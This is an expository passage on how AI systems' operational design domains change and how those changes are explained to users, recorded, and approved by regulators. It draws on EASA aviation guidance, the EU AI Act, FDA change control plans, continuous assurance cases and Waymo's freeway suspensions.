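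Tan compares the ODD to the boundary humans set around an AI's authority. The AI may revise the system freely inside that boundary and has no authority outside it. Taken literally, this would rule out self-evolution, because a system that extended its own ODD would be extending its own authority. Distinguishing the declared ODD from the competence region mostly resolves the conflict. For example, a network can install a new radio that lets it deliver 40 packets per second while its declared maximum stays at 30. A person can then use the sandbox results as evidence when deciding whether to raise the declared limit.

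## How changes of domain are explained to people

People who drive with a new limit, approve it or investigate an accident need to understand why the domain changed. Suppose an automated car slows from 110 to 95 km/h in fog and its driver asks why. A full answer covers three questions:

- Behaviour: why did the car slow down? It was driving faster than its limit for these conditions.
- Status: why did 110 km/h count as outside its domain? Visibility was 60 m, and the limit in such fog is 95 km/h.
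- Change: why is the limit 95 km/h when it was 110 last week? The roadside sensor that helps the car now has a shorter range.

Telling the driver about the fog answers the behaviour and status questions. But a driver who passed the same place at 110 km/h in equally thick fog last week still wouldn't know what had changed.

Most explanation methods address only behaviour. Two common ones, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. They could show that a blurred patch of road made the car's network less confident, but not that last week's limit was higher, because the calculation doesn't include the earlier version. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, point out that most explainable AI research concerns a single model, while people affected by an update have to compare two.

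A domain monitor that checks named conditions can show a driver whether the system is within its operational design domain, but an alarm based on the neural network's internal values means little to them.

### Who needs an explanation, and how soon

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application arrives at its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It separates end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, from developers, certification authorities and accident investigators. The second group wants to know how the model works inside, which would only distract a pilot. Applied to a moving boundary, the division leads to roughly these needs:

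| Audience | What they need | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot or driver | The new limit and what to do differently | Before the next trip, or in time to react if the limit changes on the way |
| Developer | What changed, and how the system performs on both sides of the old limit | Before the next update |
| Certification authority | Both limits, with evidence for the new one | Before approving it |
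| Accident investigator | The limits, software versions and inputs at the time | Afterwards, possibly years later |

When end users should get an explanation depends on the situation. If a system can lower the undercarriage by itself, EASA wants the crew to know beforehand, because this affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the explanation can come afterwards. A warning about unsafe operating conditions must be immediate, since the user has to take corrective action.

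EASA also counts what users learn in training as a kind of explanation, because they use it to work out why the system acts as it does. When a boundary moves, this knowledge goes out of date. A pilot trained on the old limits might mistake a correct handover for a fault.

Investigators depend on recordings, and EASA wants these to contain enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, along with the results of the domain monitor. On an aircraft, the recorder's memory has to survive a crash. If limits can change during operation, the recorder should also store which limits applied at each moment, so that investigators don't compare the flight with the wrong ODD.

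In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's limitations and assumptions as well as its outputs. The newest draft of its guidance also covers operations in which the end user is remote or absent. When there is no end user, there is nobody to warn during the flight, so the recordings and the explanations for developers and authorities matter more.

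### Systems that explain themselves

Ideally, a system that changes its own domain would also explain the change. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews research on self-explainability. A search of four digital libraries in April 2025 found 507 papers published after 2000, and screening left 105. Thirteen of those were themselves reviews, and only 24 of the other 92 met the survey's definition of self-explainability.

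By that definition, a system must explain its behaviour while it is in use. Each explanation must include the relevant features, at least one reason and the resulting steps, as in "the car slowed to 95 km/h because visibility fell to 60 m". Explaining a model's capabilities and limitations is a separate category, so a system can count as self-explaining without explaining where its domain ends. One of the reviewed papers summarises an agent's behaviour after failures so that people can learn its limits. These summaries would help with the status question, but they did not meet the survey's definition of an explanation.

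Beyer and colleagues also rank systems from Level 0, with no explanations, to Level 5, which covers past, future and hypothetical behaviour for every relevant audience. Of the 24 approaches, eleven were mainly concepts. Eight were at Level 1, where an explanation exists but the system doesn't offer it unprompted. Five reached Level 2, where the system detects when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it. Tailoring explanations to different audiences begins at Level 3, so no working approach could yet serve both a pilot and an investigator, as EASA's division requires. Explaining a change of domain probably requires some of Level 5, because it involves hypothetical behaviour, such as what the car would have done last week in today's fog.

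The survey does not count how many explanations researchers tested on people. It reports that many researchers preferred numerical measures because tests with people are slow and expensive. Evaluation has no accepted standard, and 22 of the 105 papers named it as future work. Beyer and colleagues also found no tests of how robust self-explanations are, such as whether an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly.

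Groups of systems have received even less attention. Only four papers proposed distributing their approach over several agents as future work, and only one of those approaches was self-explaining. Most explanations were for human users and experts, and the survey recommends a standard way for systems to explain themselves to each other. A roadside sensor could then send the reason for its shorter range along with the new figure, and the car could pass it on to its driver.

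### Joint actions without a complete explanation

Even if every member of a group explains its own actions correctly, the group's action may remain unexplained. In the earlier example of the leaked customer record, the database agent can explain that it sent the record to provide context. The email agent can explain that it received some text and an instruction to notify the customer. Neither explanation accounts for the leak, because neither agent has information about both the record's confidentiality and its final destination.

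People can also mean different things when they ask what went wrong. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, distinguishes the error that starts a failure, the point after which nobody can undo the failure, and a missed opportunity to recover. In the leak, the database agent made the first error by copying the whole record. The failure became irreversible when the email agent sent the message, and the missed opportunity was to check the text and address just before that. A company that looked only for the first error would fix the database agent and leave the email agent unchanged.

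Someone therefore has to combine the records of all the members. This is difficult if the agents belong to different companies, and the combined log may itself contain the confidential data.

### How an update makes an explanation false

An explanation applies to a particular version of a system. Suppose a car leaves its domain in heavy rain because its camera loses the lane markings, and the display gives this reason. After an update, the network relies mainly on a laser scanner, which fails in equally heavy rain. The limit is the same, but the displayed reason is now false.

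Explanations that come from a separate model are especially easy to leave out of date when the system changes. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree on an income classifier's correct and incorrect answers to identify where the classifier was likely to be wrong. If developers retrained the classifier but not the tree, users would receive an outdated account of the classifier's strengths and weaknesses. Even before any retraining, the tree was only 66% accurate in predicting whether the classifier was right.

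Pu and colleagues therefore call for new tests of an explanation after an update. One method is to remove the feature that supposedly caused the behaviour. In the rain example, engineers could erase the lane markings from recorded images. If this lowers the old network's confidence but hardly affects the new one's, the explanation no longer applies. An updated language model's own explanation of why it behaves differently is weaker evidence, because models can produce plausible reasoning for answers that contradict each other.

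An investigator who runs the updated software on data from an earlier accident may get an explanation that is correct for the updated version but not for the version involved in the accident. Developers therefore need to keep the old version, together with its memory and settings.

### What a system ought to do

A domain can also change because people revise their view of what a system should be doing, even if its abilities stay the same. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose a "moral ODD" for such limits. Meaningful human control is the principle that people should remain in control of systems that combine humans and AI, and morally responsible for what those systems do. A moral ODD contains only situations in which the system both can and ought to operate:

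$$D_{\text{moral}} = D_{\text{can}} \cap D_{\text{ought}}$$

A hammer can injure a person, but people ought to use it only for jobs such as driving nails. The limits are less obvious for an automated car, where safety may conflict with shorter journeys or with independence for older people. They are also less obvious for software that scores job applicants on their facial expressions, words and tone of voice in a video interview. An employer may want to consider more applicants and reduce discrimination, while applicants may want control over how they present themselves. Better training could enable the software to score more accents accurately, but it would not settle whether the software ought to score anybody's voice.

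The edges of a moral ODD stay blurred because people disagree and because many morally relevant qualities can't be measured. Weld inspection also has blurred limits, but more test images would give a better estimate of the error rate there, whereas more test interviews can't settle a disagreement between employers and applicants. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude that people, not the AI, should decide when to depart from the boundary, and that they may decide not to use the system at all. The paper relies on scenarios, so it offers no evidence of how well a moral ODD works in practice.

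If the employer stops scoring facial expressions, an explanation has to include who decided this and why, because sensor readings can't explain a change in a moral limit. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want developers to log such decisions and link them to the system's actions in both directions, so that people are aware of their responsibility when they decide, and anyone who later examines a consequence can find the decisions that led to it.

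### A record of one change

A change record can provide these links for technical limits too. Here is an invented one for the car in fog, using the braking assumptions from the earlier example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old limit | 110 km/h in fog with 60 m visibility, if a roadside sensor covers the next 150 m |
| New limit | 95 km/h in the same fog, if the sensor covers the next 120 m |
| Trigger | Version 4.2 of the sensor software has a shorter range for dark vehicles than version 4.1 |
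| Evidence | In 300 tests in fog, version 4.2 detected every dark vehicle at 120 m but missed 31 at 150 m; the car stops from 95 km/h within 114 m |
| Approver | The manufacturer's head of safety, by name |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or at the next update of the car or the sensor |
| Way back | Reinstall version 4.1, repeat the tests at 150 m and ask the same person to approve 110 km/h again |

The record is enough to answer the change question for a driver or an authority, but a developer would still have to compare the two versions to find out why 4.2 is worse at detecting dark vehicles. For the status question, the record contains the limit, but the car's speed and the visibility at that moment have to come from the domain monitor's log. The record doesn't cover the behaviour question, so an investigator would need the driving software's log to learn why the car braked gently instead of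 stopping on the hard shoulder.

The evidence field lets a reader judge how strong the case is. If the tests were independent, 300 detections without a miss support a miss rate below 1% at 120 m, with 95% confidence. An authority might find that too weak for a motorway and ask for more tests.

Expiry needs care when the change is a restriction. If the car returned to the old limit after 90 days, it would drive at 110 km/h with a sensor that still had the shorter range. The safe default is the speed the car's own sensors allow, about 65 km/h, until somebody renews the record.

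Pu and colleagues separate three kinds of responsibility: which change contributed to an outcome, who had which duties, and who must answer for the decision. Naming the trigger and the approver in the record covers the first and third, but the record should also name whoever had the duty to test the sensor's range before the update took effect.

A system that learns after every example can't have a record like this for each update, but its developers could write one whenever a test score crosses the pass mark.

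### Whether people act on what they are told

An explanation of a new limit is useful only if people adjust how they rely on the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) represents a user's picture of an AI as a function that marks each input as trusted or not. If that picture exactly matched what the system could do before an update, the user would afterwards trust it too much in conditions it could no longer handle and too little in conditions it had become able to handle.

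Behzad and colleagues tested whether information about an AI's limits helps the people using it. They asked 272 people to judge, in 40 cases each, whether an individual earned more than $80,000. One group worked alone, and the others received predictions from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Some of them saw only the prediction. Others also learned that the AI was 80% accurate overall, saw its confidence in each case, or saw its accuracy for similar individuals.

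Any information about performance improved people's decisions compared with having none. Confidence scores and accuracy for similar cases both helped people judge when to trust the AI, and accuracy for similar cases seemed slightly better. But the researchers had chosen the AI's eight errors so that the extra information gave a warning in only four of them. Someone who always followed the AI would score 80%, and someone who overruled it in exactly those four cases would score 90%. They would still miss the other four errors, where the AI looked reliable, because a description of limits can't protect people from weaknesses it leaves out.

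More explanation can also make people too cautious. According to research summarised in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), explanations that contrast alternatives reduce over-reliance on AI but increase under-reliance. Training people on their own and the AI's strengths and weaknesses makes the two more likely to work well together.

Distrust can outlast the errors that caused it. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five badly calibrated predictions, especially confident wrong ones, lowered trust over many later interactions. When the errors affected one type of input, people lost trust in the system for that type. If a car handled rain badly for a week, its driver might therefore still take over in rain long after an update had fixed the problem.

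People's reports also don't fully predict their behaviour. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 people 30 videos in which an automated car might need a driver to take over. The system was accurate 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Reported trust quickly adjusted to the accuracy, but behaviour still depended on whether participants had started with too much trust or too little. A driver who says they understand a new limit may therefore still drive according to the old one.

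The study by Solomon and colleagues comes closest to the question of how to explain a change, because participants had to judge an update. Participants corrected a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, the software proposed a new policy (a set of rules for how the agent moves) that best matched their corrections. One group received only a notice of the update. The others watched the old and new policies side by side, either on the same board, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

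Participants who saw the largest difference were significantly better at recognising whether the update had helped or harmed the agent, especially when it had done harm. The demonstrations also countered their tendency to assume that their feedback had improved the agent.

However, showing the largest difference can be misleading. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the better average score over 18 boards. Suppose an update raises the score by 6 points on one board and lowers it by 1 point on each of the other 17. The demonstration would show the 6-point gain, although the average score falls by about 0.6. For a change of domain, developers could show the largest loss beside the largest gain and state how often the conditions that produce each one occur.

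## Who approves a change of domain

An authority approves a particular version of a system for a particular use, and both can change afterwards. Suppose it has approved version 4 of a car's driving software for dry motorways. That approval does not cover version 5 on the same roads, because the competence region may have moved. It also does not cover version 4 on wet motorways, because nobody has tested it there.

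*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for the US Department of Defense that allows for systems that learn after release. It defines assurance as grounds for confidence that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". It treats learning after release as drift inside the system, alongside worn sensors and changing input data. A declaration of assurance should therefore depend on continued work, such as retesting at intervals or after particular events.

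That work is expensive, as Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out for railways. Regulators have responded in different ways. European aviation regulators plan to rule out learning during operation, while EU law on AI and US rules for medical devices let developers plan some changes in advance.

### Aviation: changing tasks, frozen models

In human-AI collaboration, a pilot and an AI system can redistribute their tasks during a flight. EASA's guidance handles this with two terms. The allocation scheme contains every task that the AI may ever receive, and it stays fixed. The allocation pattern contains the tasks that the AI has at the moment, and it may change dynamically. If $S$ is the scheme and $P(t)$ the pattern at time $t$, then

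$$P(t) \subseteq S$$

For example, a scheme might contain speed, trim and the choice of radio frequency. The AI starts the descent controlling only speed, and the pilot hands over trim when the air gets rough. The handover changes the pattern but stays within the scheme. If the pilot asked the AI to choose a new route, the AI would have to refuse, because that task is outside the scheme.

A fixed scheme gives the authority something stable to approve, but it can still require a lot of testing. Three tasks allow eight patterns, from the AI doing none of them to all three, and 56 possible changes from one pattern to another. Ten tasks allow 1,024 patterns and more than a million changes. Testing each task separately wouldn't show whether a pilot can take back several at once when the AI reaches the limit of its ODD. An applicant would probably have to permit only a few patterns and test the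 changes between them.

EASA allows much less flexibility in the model itself. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, applies to models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. EASA expects the system to check during operation that its inputs stay within the limits for which the developer has established the system's performance. The paper is not law, but EASA says applicants can use it to prepare for approval until binding rules exist.

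EASA is now preparing those rules. In November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation trade press, quotes the agency's position that online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". Developers may still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. Operators would have to monitor performance continuously with measurable indicators and keep records that investigators can trace. A further proposal will connect these general requirements to existing aviation rules.

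The proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, but a developer can finish this kind of training before release, so its inclusion doesn't imply that aircraft may learn in flight. EASA's announcement does not mention any relaxation on that point. When no human end user is present, somebody or something else has to respond to a domain alarm. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, describes one option, an independent system that takes over the human's monitoring role. The post also describes "shadow operations", which collect data from real service. A developer could use such data to support a wider domain before asking for approval.

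Monitoring the ODD is only part of monitoring performance. Dario and colleagues note that a system may perform worse outside its ODD without becoming unsafe, so an alarm that it has left the ODD doesn't prove a hazard. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* proposes using limits derived from data as an early warning that feeds into EASA's continuous safety assessment. Those limits would detect unfamiliar conditions, but an operator would still need performance indicators to detect a model that had become worse in familiar ones.

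Re-approval takes so much work because of the evidence required. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants applicants to show that there are no safety gaps inside the ODD. It suggests dividing the ODD into small boxes and checking whether each has enough data and whether the model is stable there. The collision-avoidance ODD for horizontal advice described earlier has sixteen attributes. Splitting each attribute's range in half gives 65,536 boxes, and splitting it into ten parts gives $10^{16}$, far too many to fill with data.

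If each range has ten parts and the applicant widens the domain by adding an eleventh part to one range, a tenth more boxes need evidence. Retraining the model adds no boxes, but it makes the test results in all the existing boxes out of date. The applicant can reuse the test data but has to run the tests again.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers many industries. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes the Act's particularly demanding duties for high-risk systems, which are systems whose intended purpose affects safety or people's rights. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

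Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and has at least one of two effects. It either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. In symbols,

$$\text{substantial} = \text{unplanned} \land (\text{affects compliance} \lor \text{alters purpose})$$

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For high-risk systems that keep learning after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to meet the requirements.

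Software that ranks job applications is an example, since the Act treats recruitment as high-risk. Suppose its provider plans to retrain it every week on recruiters' decisions. The documentation specifies a minimum accuracy for each language and a limit on differences between groups of applicants. A weekly update that stays within these bounds needs no new assessment. If the provider starts selling the software to choose employees for promotion, the weekly plan doesn't cover this change of purpose. Adding Portuguese may also need a new assessment, depending on whether the provider planned for new languages and how it meant to test them.

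For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The "advance approval" may therefore come from the same company that later makes the changes. An authority can inspect the documentation afterwards, but nobody outside the company has to agree beforehand that the bounds are tight enough. Under Article 25, a company other than the original provider takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.

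The rule for learning systems doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, because the Act leaves them mainly to their own sectors' laws. Those laws must take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, and EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to that section. The exemption for planned changes is in another section, so EASA's refusal to allow learning in operation doesn't contradict the Act.

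The dates are also changing. Most rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to a document from the Council of the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On 6 May 2026 negotiators reached a compromise on amending the Act, and the Council of the EU (2026) confirmed it. Providers should take their deadlines from the amended law instead of the 2024 text. The amending regulation also changes the EU's basic law on aviation safety.

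### Change plans for medical devices

*Update Opacity* notes that regulators of medical software have been moving from approving a product once to controlling changes over its lifetime. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this through predetermined change control plans, which Congress explicitly authorized in 2022. The manufacturer submits a plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both.

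According to the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan has three parts:

- A description of the modifications that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for carrying them out, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the modifications might affect one another.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. A plan can include a limited extension, such as making the software work with another model of scanner, but the device must keep its intended use.

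Plans of this kind are already in use. Caption Guidance, which helps people take ultrasound images of the heart, reached the US market with one in 2020. An illustrative plan in the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on modifications to learning software shows the limits more clearly. It covers software that monitors intensive-care patients' heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to reduce false alarms as long as the software detects at least as many real emergencies as before. It also allows the manufacturer to retrain the software so that it performs more evenly across patient groups.

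If an update reduces false alarms under these conditions, the manufacturer can release it to hospitals without a new review. In the FDA's other scenario, the manufacturer finds that the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. Prediction could be more valuable than fewer false alarms, but it needs a new review because the plan didn't include it. Doctors would use an advance warning differently from an alarm about current instability, and the original tests didn't examine that use.

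The pass marks need to be exact. Suppose the old version detects 380 of 400 emergencies in a test and the new version detects 376. The difference could be due to chance or a real loss of sensitivity. If the plan only requires that sensitivity not fall, the manufacturer has to interpret the result after seeing it, when it has a finished update to release. The plan should state beforehand how large a loss is allowed, how certain the manufacturer must be and which patients the test must include.

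The FDA's procedure has an outside reviewer check the plan, whereas the AI Act relies on self-assessment for recruitment software. But the FDA's reviewer sees only the protocol and not the future versions of the software, so if the protocol leaves out a group of patients, every update can pass while it makes the software worse for them.

### Assurance cases that operation can reopen

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Developers have usually written it before release. A continuous assurance case links each claim to its assumptions, so that operational data can confirm or refute them.

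*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. Some monitors check assumptions directly, and others track a confidence score for each claim. If an assumption fails, or confidence falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the software marks the claim as reopened. After an update, it classifies claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. People then decide which evidence to renew first, based on its cost and the claim's importance to safety.

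The car in fog from earlier sections can serve as an example. The claim is that it can stop safely from 95 km/h when a roadside sensor covers the next 120 m:

| Assumption | How operation can test it | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor detects dark vehicles at 120 m | When a vehicle comes within the car's own 60 m range, check whether earlier messages included it | Slow to the speed that the car's own sensors allow, about 65 km/h |
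| The car can brake at 4 m/s² | Compare brake pressure with deceleration during normal stops | Recalculate the limit; at 3 m/s² it is 86 km/h |
| The car starts braking within a second of losing the link | Record when messages stop and when braking begins | Stop using the sensor to justify a higher speed |

Confidence can also change gradually. The sensor's 300 tests without a miss gave about 95% confidence that its miss rate was below 1%. If the developers had no opinion about the rate before testing, and the sensor then misses four of the next 200 dark vehicles that cars pass in fog, that confidence falls to 56%. A single miss among the first 100 of those vehicles would lower it to 91%, which is enough to reopen a claim that requires 95% confidence.

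Many monitors produce only a yes or no, as *CUBICS* (2026) points out, which is too little information for such a calculation. It can also be unclear whether a condition such as rain applies, so a detection failure may count towards the wrong claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) summarises an approach by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy in which engineers start with possible objections to each claim, identify what evidence would support them, and then monitor for that evidence. In the fog example, the objection "the sensor misses dark vehicles" leads to the check in the first row of the table.

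A continuous case could also reduce the work of re-approval. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that if an updated component still meets the agreed conditions at its interface, only that component may need new evidence. For example, if a new camera network still detects obstacles with the agreed range and accuracy, the claims about braking might remain valid. If the update changes the network's output, for example by merging cyclists and pedestrians into one class, several later claims may fail. Even a change in the input data that isn't dangerous can invalidate a monitor's calibration.

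These proposals are at an early stage. Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the part that works before release. In a scenario where a robot inspects a nuclear store, their software regenerates parts of the argument when the formal specifications or test results change. The monitoring and update phases remain a design, and the proposal by Zheng and colleagues is a research agenda. Neither shows that an authority could rely on a continuous case in service. A monitor can reopen only claims that somebody has linked to it. The authority and the developer also need to agree beforehand whether, when a claim reopens, the system must stop, restrict its domain or carry on while people investigate.

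### Waymo's return to the freeway

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026, recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The restriction followed incidents in which the taxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

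Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that several cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

Opening freeways to the cars changed the declared domain, and so did each pause. Software fixes are meant to change competence. By returning to freeways in July, Waymo in effect declared that the cars could now handle the domain, and the later incidents are evidence against that. A written limit would not have been enough, because either closed freeways were inside the declared domain and the cars could not handle them, or they were outside it and the cars failed to detect that they had left.

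Fixing known failures is also weak evidence that the system will handle new roadworks, because roadworks differ in their cones, signs, lane layouts and people directing traffic. Even a test that looks thorough can miss a rare weakness. In an invented example, 300 tests without a failure, each in a different closure, would still allow a failure rate of 1%, as with the roadside sensor. At that rate, a fleet that met 100 closures a day would average one failure a day.

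A limit to "freeways without closures" is useful only if the car can recognise a closure in time, and cars had failed to do so. California's broader restriction also covers open freeways, and a map is enough to enforce it. When a monitor can't reliably detect the edge of a condition, the authority may have to exclude a larger area that the operator can enforce. The restriction applied only in California, but the software has the same weakness in other states, so the nationwide pause is reasonable.

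In its defence, Waymo can cite its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. As of 18 November, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. This record is a good argument against withdrawing the cars altogether, but a much weaker one about construction closures on freeways, which make up a tiny part of those miles. The data end before the July return.

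The case also shows that a change can reach the road without anyone outside the company approving it first. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal regulators don't have to approve a recall remedy before its release. California can restrict a permit, but it does so in response to failures on public roads. An independent test of the corrected software in unfamiliar closures, before the cars returned in July, might have revealed the problem earlier.

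### Approving changes in advance or one at a time

Re-approving every change gives an outside reviewer a chance to notice what the developer missed, but it delays corrections. If a review takes three months, a fleet with a known detection fault has to spend that time parked or driving with the fault. Developers may respond by saving up changes for one large release, which makes it harder to find which change caused a new problem. Individual review is impossible for software that changes after every example.

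Advance approval is faster, but the limits in the plan then have to replace a reviewer's check of each update. Each update has to meet the same fixed pass marks as the approved version, or small losses will add up. The tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unsuitable updates, a developer who tries 20 such updates has a 64% chance that at least one passes, even without intending to cheat. A plan can reduce this risk by requiring fresh test data and a record of failed attempts. For small models, a certified range of parameter values could add another limit.

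A sensible division would depend on how well the parties can describe the change beforehand:

| Change | Approval in advance? |
|---|---|
| A car slows down or avoids certain roads after a fault | Yes, once testers have checked the rule and the fallback |
| Retraining for the same ODD | Yes, if each condition has its own test and pass mark |
| A measured extension, such as from 5 to 10 mm of rain per hour | Sometimes, if the plan specifies the limit and the tests |
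| A new type of road, user or task | No |
| A fix after serious failures inside the approved domain | No, because the failures cast doubt on the tests as well as the software |

The requirement in the last row is the most burdensome, because it delays the fixes that a company wants to release quickly. Restricting the domain makes the delay easier to bear, since the fleet can keep working where its record is good, as Waymo's did on city streets, while someone independent tests the fix for the rest of the domain.

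Cooperation makes approval harder because the change may happen in somebody else's equipment. An authority could approve the car for driving in fog on condition that the roadside sensor has a range of at least 120 m. The road operator could then update the sensor freely as long as the range stays at or above 120 m. But this works only if the operator measures the range after each update and accepts responsibility for the result. European road operators currently attach a disclaimer to their advice on automation, so the authority would be relying on a commitment that the operators have not made.
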